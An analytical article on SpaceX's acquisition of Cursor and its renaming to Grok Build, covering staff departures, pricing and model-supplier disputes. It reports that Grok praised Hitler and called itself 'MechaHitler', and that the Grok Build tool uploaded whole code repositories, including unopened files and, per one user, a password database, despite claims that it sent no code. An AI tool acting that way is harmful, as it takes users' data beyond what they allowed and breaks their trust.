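Most people know Grok as a chatbot, and many know it for its scandals. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", a name Gizmodo later used in the headline *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now*. The following winter, users used it to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. Some countries banned the bot and Musk had to restrict it, as Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported for the US broadcaster PBS. SpaceX later set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026).

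SpaceX told investors in its prospectus, quoted by PC Gamer, that Grok's less restrained modes could damage the company's reputation, provoke a backlash from users and limit where it could sell its products. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters reported a similar warning that SpaceX could lose access to some markets because of investigations into the images. Prospectuses list remote risks as well as likely ones, so these warnings are not forecasts, but they show that SpaceX knew about the problem months before it put the Grok name on a tool for companies.

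Few companies were using Grok at the time. In March 2026, Enterprise Technology Research, a US research firm, asked about 500 people which AI models their companies used and planned to keep using. OpenAI's models led with 56 per cent, followed by Anthropic's Claude with 48 and Google's Gemini with 40, according to SaaStr, a site for software businesses. Grok had 7 per cent, up from 4 a year earlier. Few consumers appeared to pay for it either. IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'* cites a survey of more than 260,000 Americans in which 0.174 per cent said they paid for Grok, compared with more than 6 per cent for ChatGPT.

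These figures do not show that the scandals put buyers off. In March xAI had not yet launched a coding agent, and Grok 4.5 was four months away, so many companies may have preferred better products. Companies were also wary of Grok before the worst scandals. Ubergizmo (2025) wrote in May 2025 that Grok was losing credibility with European companies. Whether companies disliked Grok or had no use for it, Cursor was the stronger name among the customers SpaceX wanted.

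In May, commenters on the technology site Slashdot compared the two products that SpaceXSI later merged. Under Slashdot's *Elon Musk's xAI Launches 'Grok Build', Its First AI Coding Agent* (2026), phantomfive wrote that Grok was a cool name but that a $300 subscription needed more than that. Another commenter replied that Cursor worked well for $20 a month and saw no point in paying 15 times as much to test Musk's software.

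### The July 2026 upload incident

The objection about code has stronger evidence behind it. On 12 July, a researcher known as cereblab published *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), a test of the original Grok Build, the terminal tool. cereblab routed the tool's internet traffic through a program that decrypted and recorded it. The test projects contained fake passwords and files with unique markers, so a marker in the recording would show which file had left the computer.

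cereblab found that Grok Build sent a file of passwords to SpaceXAI without redacting anything. Any coding agent that runs on a remote model has to send the files it reads, as cereblab acknowledged, though a well-designed one would hide passwords. Worse, when cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files, the tool still uploaded the whole project, with the history of its changes, to SpaceXAI's storage at Google. A password that a programmer deleted long ago often survives in that history. From the recorded upload, cereblab could rebuild the project, including a marked file that the agent had never opened. A second project gave the same result.

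On a 12-gigabyte project, the tool sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and 5.5 gigabytes to storage, nearly 28,000 times as much, before cereblab stopped recording. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*.

cereblab was careful about the limits of the test. It proved that SpaceXAI received and stored the projects, not that it trained models on them, and it did not cover every type of account. One user reported something still more serious. After starting Grok Build in their home directory, they saw it upload their password database, photos and documents, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, relates. This is a single person's account, whereas cereblab published recordings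 and instructions for repeating the test.

SpaceXAI reacted quickly. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that the uploads stopped without users installing an update, which suggests that the company had switched them off from its own servers. On 13 July SpaceXAI said that it never kept code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements. It also said that it had turned off data retention by default for everyone else on 12 July. Musk promised on 13 July that the company would "completely and utterly" delete everything users had uploaded until then.

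The company said it had respected the choice of users who disabled uploads. cereblab's test appears to contradict this, unless the company meant a setting other than "Improve the model". cereblab also tested a privacy option that SpaceXAI added after the report and found that it controlled what the company kept but not what the tool sent.

On 15 July SpaceXAI released Grok Build's source code under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and reuse it. Willison counted 844,530 lines and found remains of the upload code, apparently disabled, including a function that now only returned an error. The release made it harder to hide such uploads in future. According to the software directory Amplifying, however, SpaceXAI does not accept outside contributions and published the code in one batch, without its change history. Outsiders therefore cannot see when or why the developers added the uploads.

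The source code also cannot show what happened to the data on SpaceXAI's servers. Axios pointed out that customers did not know how many of them were affected, whether anyone had looked at their code or how to check that the data had been deleted. On 14 July, only a day after Musk promised the deletion, cereblab noted that it was "not yet confirmed complete".

Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, called himself a "huge fan" in a message to Musk but objected that Grok Build seemed to have collected entire projects with sensitive information. Gergely Orosz argued in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that companies give access to their code only to suppliers they trust, and that Grok Build might need years without another incident to earn that trust. Orosz contrasted it with Cursor, which indexes a project on the user's computer and does not store the code on its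 servers. Orosz thought the Grok team could have avoided the mistake by asking Cursor's team.

In July Cursor could tell worried customers that Grok Build was another company's product. On 30 November SpaceXSI gave that name to Cursor's editor, which had the better record, and a security officer who looks up "Grok Build" will now find reports of the upload incident. SpaceXSI chose the Grok Build name even though the terminal tool that first had it now runs on Cursor's harness.

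### What a new name can change

The simplest reply is that programmers care more about what a tool does than what it is called. SpaceXSI says "the core app experience is unchanged", including the code editor and third-party models, and it has kept the logo. Guillermo Rauch, head of the hosting company Vercel, told IBTimes UK that developers often change models and could move to Grok in large numbers if it beat its rivals on speed, cost or capability.

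In IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), Arnal Dayaratna wrote on 3 September that Grok 4.6 had gained "meaningful adoption" in Cursor and was better regarded by its users than in the industry at large. Dayaratna gave no figures, and some of the use may have come from people who never changed the default. The adoption shows that a Grok model can win over sceptical users, but because they used it inside a product called Cursor, it is equally good evidence for keeping the editor's name.

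A low price could also help offset Grok's reputation, and tbreak called Grok 4.6's low price "the pitch". But Orosz had predicted in July that SpaceX would have to undercut its rivals massively before any security team approved Grok Build. If that is right, SpaceX is charging less partly because of Grok's reputation, and could charge more for a product under a trusted name.

Many of the objections predate the plan to drop the name. When SpaceX announced the purchase in June, one user wrote on Cursor's forum, in *SpaceX buying Cursor for $60 Billion. Thoughts*, that they would cancel that day because there could be "no worse owner". Another was excited about SpaceX's computing power, and a third wanted the company to spend the money on fixing a bug. A few posts are weak evidence of what more than a million paying users think, but the angry one was about Musk, and keeping the Cursor name would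 not have resolved that complaint. Nor would it have resolved the worry about neutrality. SpaceX gained an interest in favouring Grok when it bought Cursor, and the editor still had its old name when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models.

Real independence would have done more than keeping the name. A separately managed Cursor could have published rules for how its automatic mode chooses a model and kept its customers' data from Grok's developers. That separation would have had to start early, because Cursor had already shared such data for Grok 4.5.

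The name itself mainly affects reputation and purchasing. Suppose a bank forbids its staff to use Grok products but approved Cursor two years ago. Under the old name, the approval might have continued without review. Now the bank's programmers open an application called Grok Build, and somebody has to decide whether the ban applies. That is bad for sales but may be good for the bank, which does have a new supplier to assess. A neutral-sounding name on a product SpaceX owns could have kept customers from noticing the conflict of interest that worried the critics.

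## What happened to Cursor's staff

SpaceX paid partly for Cursor's engineers, so the case for absorbing Cursor depends partly on whether they stay. SpaceX keeps the editor's code if they leave, but software is harder to improve without the people who know why it works as it does. Almost all the evidence about the staff comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and several important details are public only through other outlets' summaries of its reports.

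### From one company to several teams

Cursor employees began moving to xAI, Musk's AI unit, before any deal. In March 2026 xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who had joined Cursor together in June 2025 and jointly ran its product engineering, according to FinTech Weekly's *The Two Engineers Who Scaled Cursor to $2 Billion*. xAI badly needed managers. Six of its twelve co-founders had left since January, and only two remained besides Musk, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*.

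The two companies signed the purchase option on 19 April, two days before they announced their partnership, according to the merger agreement in SpaceX's investor filing, *Form 8-K* (2026). Within weeks, Cursor employees were visiting xAI's offices to meet the staff and discuss their work, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Cursor Staff Meet With xAI Employees as Layoffs, Exits Mount*. More people then left xAI, some in a round of job cuts. This gave Cursor's staff an early look at how their probable new employer treated people, though the order of events does not prove that the visits led to the cuts.

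Cursor still formally exists as a SpaceX subsidiary, but it does not operate as a separate unit. According to 新智元's account of the 6 August meeting, managers told employees that SpaceXAI would divide them among its own teams and, within days of the sale closing, move them into its Slack workspace, operating systems and reporting lines. The Slack move began on Monday 17 August, going by the date in Pearl's article, three days after the sale closed. The company also encouraged Cursor's staff to visit SpaceX's Silicon Valley offices and to read *Liftoff*, a book about SpaceX's desperate early years.

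The new reporting lines matter much more than the new chat software, because a manager assigns an employee's work, judges it and has a say in pay. A programmer who spent two years on Cursor's agent harness among Cursor colleagues may now report to someone focused mainly on the next Grok model. This can spread useful knowledge through SpaceXAI, but it can also break up a group whose members stayed partly because they liked working together.

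The founders and Milich received senior or technically central posts, according to 董's summary of The Information's report of 24 August.

| Person | Role at Cursor | Reported post at SpaceXAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Truell | Co-founder and chief executive | Leadership role, reporting directly to Musk |
| Aman Sanger | Co-founder | Member of the pre-training team |
| Sualeh Asif | Co-founder | Director of machine learning |
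| Andrew Milich | Joint head of product engineering until March | Head of the product team |

The summary gives no post for Arvid Lunnemark, the fourth founder.

People from Cursor thus took over some of the most important jobs at SpaceXAI. This is a point in favour of the merger, since SpaceXAI did not simply put its own managers in charge of the newcomers. But Sanger and Asif's jobs now centre on models. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text, has little to do with the daily running of an editor. The editor could therefore get less of the founders' attention even if they all stay at SpaceX.

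These posts date from late August. The unit has since renamed itself SpaceXSI and merged its two coding tools. No public report seems to show whether it changed the posts too.

### Who left

Forty-five people left Cursor between April and late August, most of them from the product and engineering teams. They included the heads of reinforcement learning, design and brand, as well as the general counsel and the senior vice-president for global strategic accounts, according to 董.

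Some of these losses matter more than others. The general counsel and the head of brand had less to do at SpaceX, whatever they thought of the merger, because it has its own lawyers and was about to retire the brand. The loss of the head of reinforcement learning is more serious because Cursor and SpaceXAI had used that method to train their joint Grok models. The head of strategic accounts presumably dealt with the large customers whom SpaceXAI reportedly valued. The summary does not separate people who resigned from people who lost their jobs.

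About 20 employees who had joined Cursor when it bought the code-review company Graphite also left, including Graphite's chief executive, Merrill Lutsky, who left in June. 董 dates the purchase to early 2026, but Fortune (2025) reported it on 19 December, so it may have been announced in December and completed in early 2026. Truell told Fortune at the time that Cursor had concentrated on writing code and Graphite on reviewing it, and that the two together could make something better. Cursor then built Graphite's review technology into Origin, its code-storage service. Many of the people who knew that technology best had left by the time Origin opened for public testing, in the week after the SpaceX sale closed.

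Cursor had itself absorbed a start-up, Graphite, and lost a good part of Graphite's staff within about eight months. SpaceX's approach may have hastened those exits, since the April agreement came only four months after the Graphite deal. The episode is still a warning for SpaceX that a buyer can keep a technology but quickly lose the people who built it, even when both companies are in the same business and the buyer's chief executive speaks warmly of the match.

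It is unclear whether the 45 include the Graphite group. If they do, about 25 other people left, and if not, the total is about 65.

Nearly all of these departures came before Cursor was absorbed into SpaceX, so it is hard to blame them on the absorption. The count covers a little over four months, and only the last ten days fell after the closing. Staff first heard on 6 August that the Cursor name would probably be dropped. Somebody who resigned in May could have been reacting to the prospect of working for Musk, but not to the new teams or the Grok name.

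Cursor was also changing for its own reasons. In its early years it had few managers, and engineers sometimes released changes without a conventional code review. This was fast, but when something broke it was often unclear who was responsible. As the company grew, it added middle managers and more formal procedures. In February it introduced an AI system that checks code before release and determines whether a human engineer needs to review it. In the summer it began drafting its first formal security policy. These changes gave programmers who had joined for the early freedom a reason to leave, regardless of who owned the company, though customers would probably welcome most of the changes.

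Not everyone was unhappy about the sale. According to Pearl, employees greeted the June announcement with rocket emojis on Slack. This is weak evidence of how staff felt, because people who dislike a takeover rarely tell the whole company.

### Forty-five out of a thousand

Forty-five departures are about 4.5 per cent of Cursor's thousand or so employees. At that pace, the company would lose roughly 13 per cent of its staff in a year.

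That rate understates the losses among the people who built the editor. The staff had grown more than fourfold in twelve months, from about 250 people. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it numbered around 630 in late April and averaged 800 over the following four months. The loss is 5.6 per cent of that average, or 16 per cent a year.

The mix of staff makes a larger difference. Most of the new employees worked in sales and marketing, while most of those who left worked in product and engineering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of the thousand employees and 30 of the 45 who left worked in product and engineering. Those teams would have lost 10 per cent of their people in four months, equivalent to 27 per cent a year, while the company kept growing. If all 45 had been among the 250 people employed a year earlier, that group would have lost 18 per cent. The true figure is almost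 certainly lower, but it could still be several times the company average.

In other respects the 13 per cent is too high. Some of the 45 would have left anyway, and only departures above the normal number can be attributed to the deal. Cursor has published no earlier figure for comparison. The months around a takeover are also a bad basis for an annual rate, since people who have been thinking of leaving often decide when the terms become clear. If many of the 45 did so, departures would have slowed afterwards, unless others were waiting for the sale to close, which would have increased them.

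The count does show that Cursor lost several of its senior specialists before SpaceX took control. The percentage of staff who left doesn't measure how much those losses affect the product, since one head of reinforcement learning can matter more to it than 20 recent recruits in sales.

### Pay and the incentive to stay

SpaceX expected that Cursor employees might leave. The merger agreement defines a "material adverse effect", serious damage to a business that can allow a buyer to withdraw. The definition excludes damage to Cursor's relations with its employees caused by the announcement of the deal. A wave of resignations in protest at the takeover would not have counted, so SpaceX carried much of that risk.

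SpaceX protected itself against departures through shares that Cursor employees already owned. Before the merger agreement, some of these employees signed what SpaceX calls "Revest Agreements", accepting that some of their fully earned shares would count as unearned again. In an invented example, an early engineer with $10 million in vested shares agrees to put $4 million of it back at risk and earn it again in equal monthly parts over two years. After six months, the engineer has recovered $1 million and would lose the other $3 million by leaving. Buyers often use such agreements to keep key employees, as Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* explains. A founder who stays through 2027 may therefore be staying for the shares.

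The price of the deal also gave everyone with unvested awards a reason to stay. An award granted at the November 2025 valuation roughly doubled in value, leaving aside any new shares that Cursor issued afterwards, and employees could collect the unvested part only if they stayed.

SpaceX's falling share price added to this. According to OnlyCFO's *Cursor Wins as SpaceX Investors Lose*, the shares reached $226 on 16 June and lost half their value over the next 45 days. Because SpaceX had fixed the payment in dollars, a lower price before the closing meant more shares for Cursor's staff. An unvested award worth $300,000 converts into about 1,330 SpaceX shares at $226, but into about 2,650 at $113. The second award would be worth $600,000 if the price later returned to $226, but only $150,000 if it halved again. Since the closing, the value of an engineer's unvested shares has depended heavily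 on SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, which work on a code editor cannot influence.

Other terms reportedly changed in the opposite direction. Cursor had promised employees nine months of accelerated vesting with no end date. As the sale approached, the company told them this protection would lapse in about three months, according to 董.

The effect depends on what triggers the benefit, which is not in the summary. If the trigger is dismissal, as is usual, someone earning shares worth $25,000 a month would receive an extra $225,000. Without a deadline, that employee could give an unfamiliar SpaceXAI team a fair try, knowing that dismissal would bring compensation. A deadline removes that protection from anyone dismissed after it, which makes staying less attractive, though resigning does not bring in any money either. Employees can also work out that the deadline makes it cheaper for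 the company to wait before cutting jobs.

Some contracts extend the benefit to people who resign for "good reason", such as a demotion or a large pay cut. If Cursor's did, employees with such a reason had a strong motive to leave before the deadline. A three-month period starting at the closing would have ended in mid-November, two weeks before the editor lost its name. If the period started when staff first heard of the change, it would have ended somewhat earlier. Either way, the protection has probably expired.

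Some senior managers also lost rank, and the company tied pay to new performance targets. Demoted managers lose status as well as money, and they can often find a comparable job elsewhere. The effect of targets varies more. Employees who expect to beat them may earn more and will want to stay for the payout. Others will discount the promised sum because the new owner sets the target and may change it. Cursor's staff had recent grounds for this doubt, since the company had just put a time limit on a benefit that had none.

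A more generous share policy would not necessarily have kept more people. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal through which it hired the chief executive of Windsurf, a rival code editor, along with a co-founder and about 40 senior researchers and engineers. Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of Windsurf and gave all the remaining employees their unvested shares immediately. That was fair to people whose leaders had just left, but it also removed their financial reason to stay. Three weeks later Cognition dismissed 30 of them and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so. SpaceX made most of Cursor's staff wait for their shares, which is better for retention but harder on anyone who wants to leave.

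### Departures after other acquisitions

In *Predictable Exodus*, the management researcher J. Daniel Kim used US Census records that link employees to employers. Kim compared workers from high-tech start-ups that large companies had bought with similar people those companies had hired normally. About 33 per cent of the acquired workers left within the first year, compared with 12 per cent of the regular hires.

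Cursor's 13 per cent a year is close to the lower figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods. Kim's first year begins when the workers join the buyer, while Cursor's count ends ten days after they joined. A proper comparison would run from August 2026 to August 2027. Out of a thousand Cursor employees, about 330 would leave in that year at the rate of Kim's acquired workers, or about 120 at the rate of the ordinary recruits.

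Kim attributes the gap to the fact that acquired workers never chose their new employer. People who apply for a job at a large company presumably want to work there, whereas the staff of a start-up it acquires become its employees without applying. The people most likely to leave were those who preferred working for start-ups.

By this reasoning, Cursor should retain more of its staff than Kim's average in some departments and less in others. Anyone who joined after 21 April knew that SpaceX might buy the company, and anyone who joined after 16 June knew that it intended to. Given how fast Cursor was recruiting, that could be several hundred people, many of them in sales, and they resemble Kim's ordinary recruits. The engineers who joined when Cursor was small and informal, and who made the product, are much more like the workers who left.

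The comparison is limited because census records show that a person changed employers but not whether they resigned or lost the job. Also, few of the start-ups in the study were probably similar to a company of a thousand people that sold for $60 billion, and the awards in a deal that large may keep people longer than usual.

Kim also found that acquired workers who left were more likely than other leavers to start companies, some of which competed with the buyer. Cursor's early employees have the experience to start companies and will soon have the money. SpaceX planned to exchange Cursor's stock for SpaceX shares that were not registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Holders of such shares generally must wait six months to sell them on the open market, unless the company registers them sooner. For shares issued at the closing, that period ends in mid-February 2027.

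## What changed for people who use the product

For example, a programmer might pay $20 a month for Cursor Pro, have a few unfinished agent sessions, run a nightly script that calls the `agent` command, and type "@Cursor" in Slack to request small fixes. The editor became Grok Build on 30 November, but this programmer only has to change the Slack mention.

| What the programmer had | After the renaming | What to do |
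|---|---|---|
| The installed editor | It continues as the Grok Build desktop app | Nothing |
| Unfinished agent sessions | They continue | Nothing |
| Models from Anthropic and Google | They stay available | Nothing |
| Scripts that call `agent` | They run as before | Nothing |
| "@Cursor" in Slack, GitHub, Linear or Jira | It works until 7 December | Type "@Build" |
| A Cursor Pro subscription | The price and terms stay the same | Nothing, unless the programmer wants to switch |
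| The old Agents Window | A rewritten version is in open beta | Try it or wait for the wider release |

GameBusiness.jp's *「Cursor」が「Grok Build」のデスクトップアプリに* (2026) mentions Linear and Jira, which teams use to track bugs and tasks. This makes it more likely that some automated jobs will break. If a company has set Jira to post "@Cursor" under every new bug report, somebody will probably have to edit that rule by 7 December.

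### The rewritten Agents Window

In an X post that Ehsan quotes, the company wrote that it had rewritten Cursor "from scratch" and made it 3 to 10 times faster. According to its detailed announcement, however, the rewrite covered only the Agents Window, which had become three times as responsive. People who supervise agents all day work mainly in that window. Programmers who mostly edit files by hand will notice little, because the code editor did not change.

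Cursor had released the first Agents Window only in April 2026, with version 3 of the editor, and had described it, too, as built from scratch around agents. The April claim probably referred to the interface design, since in November the company presented independence from the internals of Visual Studio Code (VS Code) as new.

The engineers made two technical changes, according to GameBusiness.jp. One was to move heavy work to separate worker threads. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor carries out one after another, and in a program of this kind a single thread usually draws the screen and responds to clicks. That thread has to redraw the screen about 60 times a second, or once every 17 milliseconds, for it to look smooth. If it also spends 200 milliseconds preparing a long conversation for display, it misses about 12 redraws and the window freezes. These freezes add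 up when dozens of agents are sending results.

A worker thread runs alongside the main thread, often on another processor core, and passes back the result. Preparing the conversation may still take 200 milliseconds, but the user can scroll and type in the meantime.

The new agent window relies less on the internals of VS Code, which Microsoft designed for people who open and edit files. A window that depends on those internals has to load some of them and keep them in memory, even for a user who only wants to see what 40 agents are doing. The new window can load just what it needs for agents, which would explain why it starts faster and uses less memory. The company designed it for tens to hundreds of agents at once, and the web version runs on the same foundation.

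The two speed claims may both be true. 凤凰网 relays the claim that switching between long conversations used to take several seconds and is now almost instant. If a switch went from 3 seconds to 0.3, it would be ten times as fast, while an ordinary click might be only three times as fast. This is a guess, since reports of the announcement don't specify the test computer, project size or number of agents. Nobody outside the company seems to have published measurements in the five days since the release.

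Even if the window responds three times faster, an agent takes about as long to finish a job. Suppose a job takes ten minutes and the user clicks 50 times while supervising it. If the window used to respond in 300 milliseconds and now responds in 100, the user saves ten seconds. The rest of the time goes to waiting for the model and running tests. The new window does feel better, which matters to people who use it all day.

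AI agents did much of the rewriting. According to 凤凰网, a small team of engineers, product managers and designers ran several agents at once and finished in weeks a job the company had expected to take months. The company said the team used Grok Build, but only the terminal tool publicly had that name at the time, so the company may have meant either product. The time saved is also hard to check, because "months" was only an estimate.

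The same release included several other functions:

- **Projects** lets several people and their agents share the background to a long job.
- **Apps** publishes what a user has made at a web address.
- **Agents SDK** is a kit for building other agents on the same harness.
- **Computer use** lets an agent operate a desktop program to check that its work looks right.
- **Agents over SSH** keeps agents working on a remote machine after the user closes the laptop.

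Not all of this was new. Projects and computer use had come out in the autumn under the Cursor name. The April window could already run agents on remote machines, according to Cursor's notes for version 3.

### What the terminal tool gained

The technical change was larger for users of the original Grok Build, the terminal tool, which moved to Cursor's agent harness. It could already plan a job and run agents in parallel, and Amplifying also lists a mode for long unattended work. With the new harness, it can divide a large job among hundreds of agents by itself, check their results and summarise them. It can also carry knowledge from one session to the next, and its agents can message one another directly. In a large migration, for example, an agent that finds that a function has been renamed could warn the agents working on other files before they also use the old name.

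A good deal of Cursor's technology went into Grok Build, starting well before Cursor's editor took the Grok Build name. *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market* (Hisokawa, 2026) reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 model became available in Grok Build on 1 June, two weeks before SpaceX committed to buying Cursor.

SpaceXSI also made it easier to switch from competing products. The `/import-claude` command copies a user's permissions, environment variables and other settings from Anthropic's Claude Code. Environment variables often contain passwords and access keys, so after the July upload incident users may want to check what the command copies. Two other commands let users continue sessions they started in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Users can also start a session on a laptop and direct it from a phone.

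The terminal tool has become much cheaper to try. Its first testers needed a $300 SuperGrok Heavy subscription. xAI later opened the beta to all SuperGrok and X Premium Plus subscribers, and by November the tool came with a plan costing $8 a month.

### Prices and subscriptions

Ehsan found no price or plan changes in the announcement of 30 November. SpaceXSI had already made such changes on 12 October with The X Subscription, a joint subscription that also covers Grok Bot.

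Before the takeover, Cursor's individual plans cost $20, $60 or $200 a month, and its team plan cost $40 per person, according to PE Collective's *Cursor Pricing* (2026). All the paid plans offered the same models but differed in how much customers could use them. The new plans also differ in which models they offer. The prices and usage below come from SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), and the usage per dollar is calculated from them.

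| Plan | Price per month | Included usage (Plus = 1) | Usage per dollar (Plus = 1) | Choice of third-party models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | – | No |
| Plus | $8 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Premium | $30 | 4 | 1.07 | Yes, for an extra charge |
| Super | $100 | 15 | 1.2 | Yes, for an extra charge |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 | 2 | Yes, for an extra charge |

The included usage covers only Grok and Composer, and the editor and the Grok apps both draw on it. Customers pay the maker's list price for Claude, GPT or Gemini from the first request, using prepaid credit.

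SpaceXSI calculates that Premium, at $30, replaces three subscriptions that together cost $90, so someone who had all three saves two thirds. But a new customer who only wants the editor and Claude pays $30 instead of the previous $20, and the $30 doesn't include any use of Claude.

A programmer on the old Pro plan can avoid this by doing nothing, because existing customers may keep their plans. These have two monthly allowances, one for Cursor's own models and one for other companies' models, according to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*. A programmer who mostly uses Claude therefore has a good reason to stay, while one who mostly uses Grok has a good reason to switch, because SpaceXSI promises at least twice as much coding with its own models as on the comparable Cursor plan. The old and new Ultra plans share a name and a $200 price, but only the old one includes an allowance for other companies'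 models.

At list prices, an agent job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $8 with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Ten such jobs a month would bring the bill on the Premium plan to $110. With Grok 4.7, the same jobs would draw on the weekly allowance first, and each job beyond it would cost $3.20. Actual bills with either model would usually be lower, because model makers charge much less for text that a model has recently read.

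Team and enterprise customers pay an extra $0.25 per million tokens on most third-party models. The charge also applies to text that the harness resends at every step of a job, and agents resend a great deal of it. For Opus 5.5, the charge raises the price of new input from $4 to $4.25 per million tokens, but more than doubles the price of resent text, from $0.20 to $0.45. SpaceXSI doesn't apply the charge to Grok, Composer or the cheapest models from other companies.

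The new prices thus steer customers towards Grok, although competing models are still available. They also have an ordinary commercial purpose, since charging separately for each request prevents the kind of loss that Cursor reportedly made in the spring. One exception is the automatic mode on individual plans from Premium up, which chooses the model for the customer and always draws on the included allowance, whichever model it chooses.

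Heavy users get about the same discount as before. Cursor's first Ultra plan, introduced in June 2025, offered 20 times the usage of Pro for ten times the price (Willison, 2025). The new Ultra offers 50 times the usage of Plus for 25 times the price. In both cases, a dollar buys twice as much usage as on the cheapest paid plan.

### Linking Grok and Cursor accounts

Before the joint subscription, customers had to link two separate accounts, which caused problems for some of them. In the forum thread *Free Cursor Ultra with Grok*, subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy asked whether their free Ultra plan lasted a month, as stated on a help page, or as long as they paid for Heavy, as stated on a banner. An employee told them to rely on the banner. One customer asked whether Cursor might later move people to "some lesser regime".

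On 21 August Cursor rewrote the help page. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation, linking now also worked for subscribers to the cheaper SuperGrok Plus, but it gave them some usage on their existing Cursor account instead of a free Ultra plan. It is unclear whether people who had already claimed Ultra kept it.

The link between a Grok subscription and a Cursor account was also permanent. One subscriber deleted a Cursor account by mistake and could not connect the Grok subscription to a new one, because the system still tied it to the deleted account. Another found the subscription attached to an old account they had not chosen, and their benefits disappeared after half a day. The employee acknowledged the fault but could not say when it would be fixed, and several customers complained that only an AI assistant answered their emails. Some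 customers paid for a $300 subscription and could not use part of it, but the thread attracted people with problems, so it is not evidence of how common those problems were.

With the October subscription, new customers no longer had to link accounts, and SpaceXSI added a page where existing customers could combine theirs. In August, Tech Dev Notes recorded that Cursor counted Grok Bot use on the customer's Cursor account, but by late November, customers on the new plans bought extra credit on Grok's website. For these customers, Cursor was already part of a Grok account when the editor dropped the Cursor name.

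### Origin

Origin, the code-hosting service, affects only people who choose to move their projects there. Users can keep their code on GitHub and still call the agent there by mentioning it. Under the new plans, Origin is included in Premium and higher tiers, but not in Plus.

Moving the code is fairly easy because every full Git copy of a project includes its complete history. What a team has built around the code, such as discussions, access rights and automated tests, is harder to move. That may help explain the reluctance 董 describes among Cursor's own staff. A team that moves would also depend on SpaceXSI for its editor, agents and code storage, and possibly for its main model.

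### Users' code and data

Cursor's documentation from late November gives the most detail about Anthropic's data retention. Customers who use Privacy Mode, a setting that protects their data, must agree to data retention before they can use Anthropic's Fable models. To prevent harm, Anthropic stores what agents send to and receive from these models, but it does not train on this data.

The notes beside the Grok models cover only prices and joint training. The privacy policy and the terms of service govern whether customers' code can be used for training. A company has good reason to read both before it renews, because Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 partly on records of how programmers worked with agents. Administrators of team plans can turn on Privacy Mode for everyone instead of leaving it to each programmer.

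Six days after the sale closed, Cursor added three questions about Grok Bot to its privacy help page, according to Tech Dev Notes. An office agent keeps a user's logins and files on a cloud computer, which raises problems that an editor mostly doesn't.

Companies that want more control can pay 10 per cent extra to have some models process their data in a particular region. They can also run cloud agents on their own machines, which keeps the project on the company's computers except for the files that the agent sends to the model. Tech Dev Notes recorded that Cursor's documentation listed guides for this from 1 September.

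## Whether rival AI companies would keep supplying models

Two weeks after SpaceX took over Cursor, OpenAI announced it would stop supplying models to the editor. It reversed the decision on 2 December, two days after the editor became Grok Build. For the three months in between, programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor did not know whether they would have to change tools or pay OpenAI directly.

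### How an editor buys its models

Cursor has no copies of Claude, GPT or Gemini. When a user picks one of them, Cursor sends the request to the maker's computers through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and the maker charges Cursor for the tokens. If the maker starts refusing these requests, the model stops working in Cursor at once. Open-weight models are an exception because Cursor can download copies and run them itself.

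Cursor's access to the leading models depends on its contracts. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company typically negotiates custom contracts with large partners to make sure that they follow its terms and that the integration is safe at scale. Cursor's contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control. Analysts had told Cursor's customers to demand a similar right.

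Such a clause protects a supplier when a competitor buys its customer. The time limit lets the customer plan again once the deadline has passed, but it also forces the supplier to decide quickly, before seeing how the new owner behaves.

Programmers can bypass the editor's contract by using their own API key, a code that identifies a paying account. They buy access from OpenAI at its standard prices and enter the key in the editor's settings, so the editor's maker no longer handles the billing.

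Suppliers also stood to lose revenue. According to Founderboat's (2025) summary of an interview with Truell, Cursor's traffic became a significant part of its suppliers' revenue, and they had to plan their capacity around it. But the same suppliers sold rival coding agents. In March, a month before SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor, Garfinkle (2026) warned in *Cursor's crossroads* that competition from Anthropic and OpenAI could bring the company to an abrupt halt.

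In June 2025, Anthropic cut off the code editor Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice because OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said at the time that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). In January 2026, Anthropic also cut off xAI's engineers, who had been using Claude through Cursor. A buyer of Cursor could therefore expect trouble with model suppliers, and SpaceX could expect more than most buyers.

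### OpenAI's notice of 28 August

OpenAI told SpaceX on 28 August that it intended to wind down the contract, and proposed 12 November as the last day. This gave SpaceX 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. A customer who had just prepaid for a year of Cursor could count on OpenAI's models for about a fifth of that year.

OpenAI said it would not give Cursor any new models during the notice period, including Astra, which it was about to release.

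The stated reason was distrust. OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, it wrote, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It gave two examples:

- After Musk bought Twitter, which now belongs to SpaceX, the company broke the terms of its contract with OpenAI.
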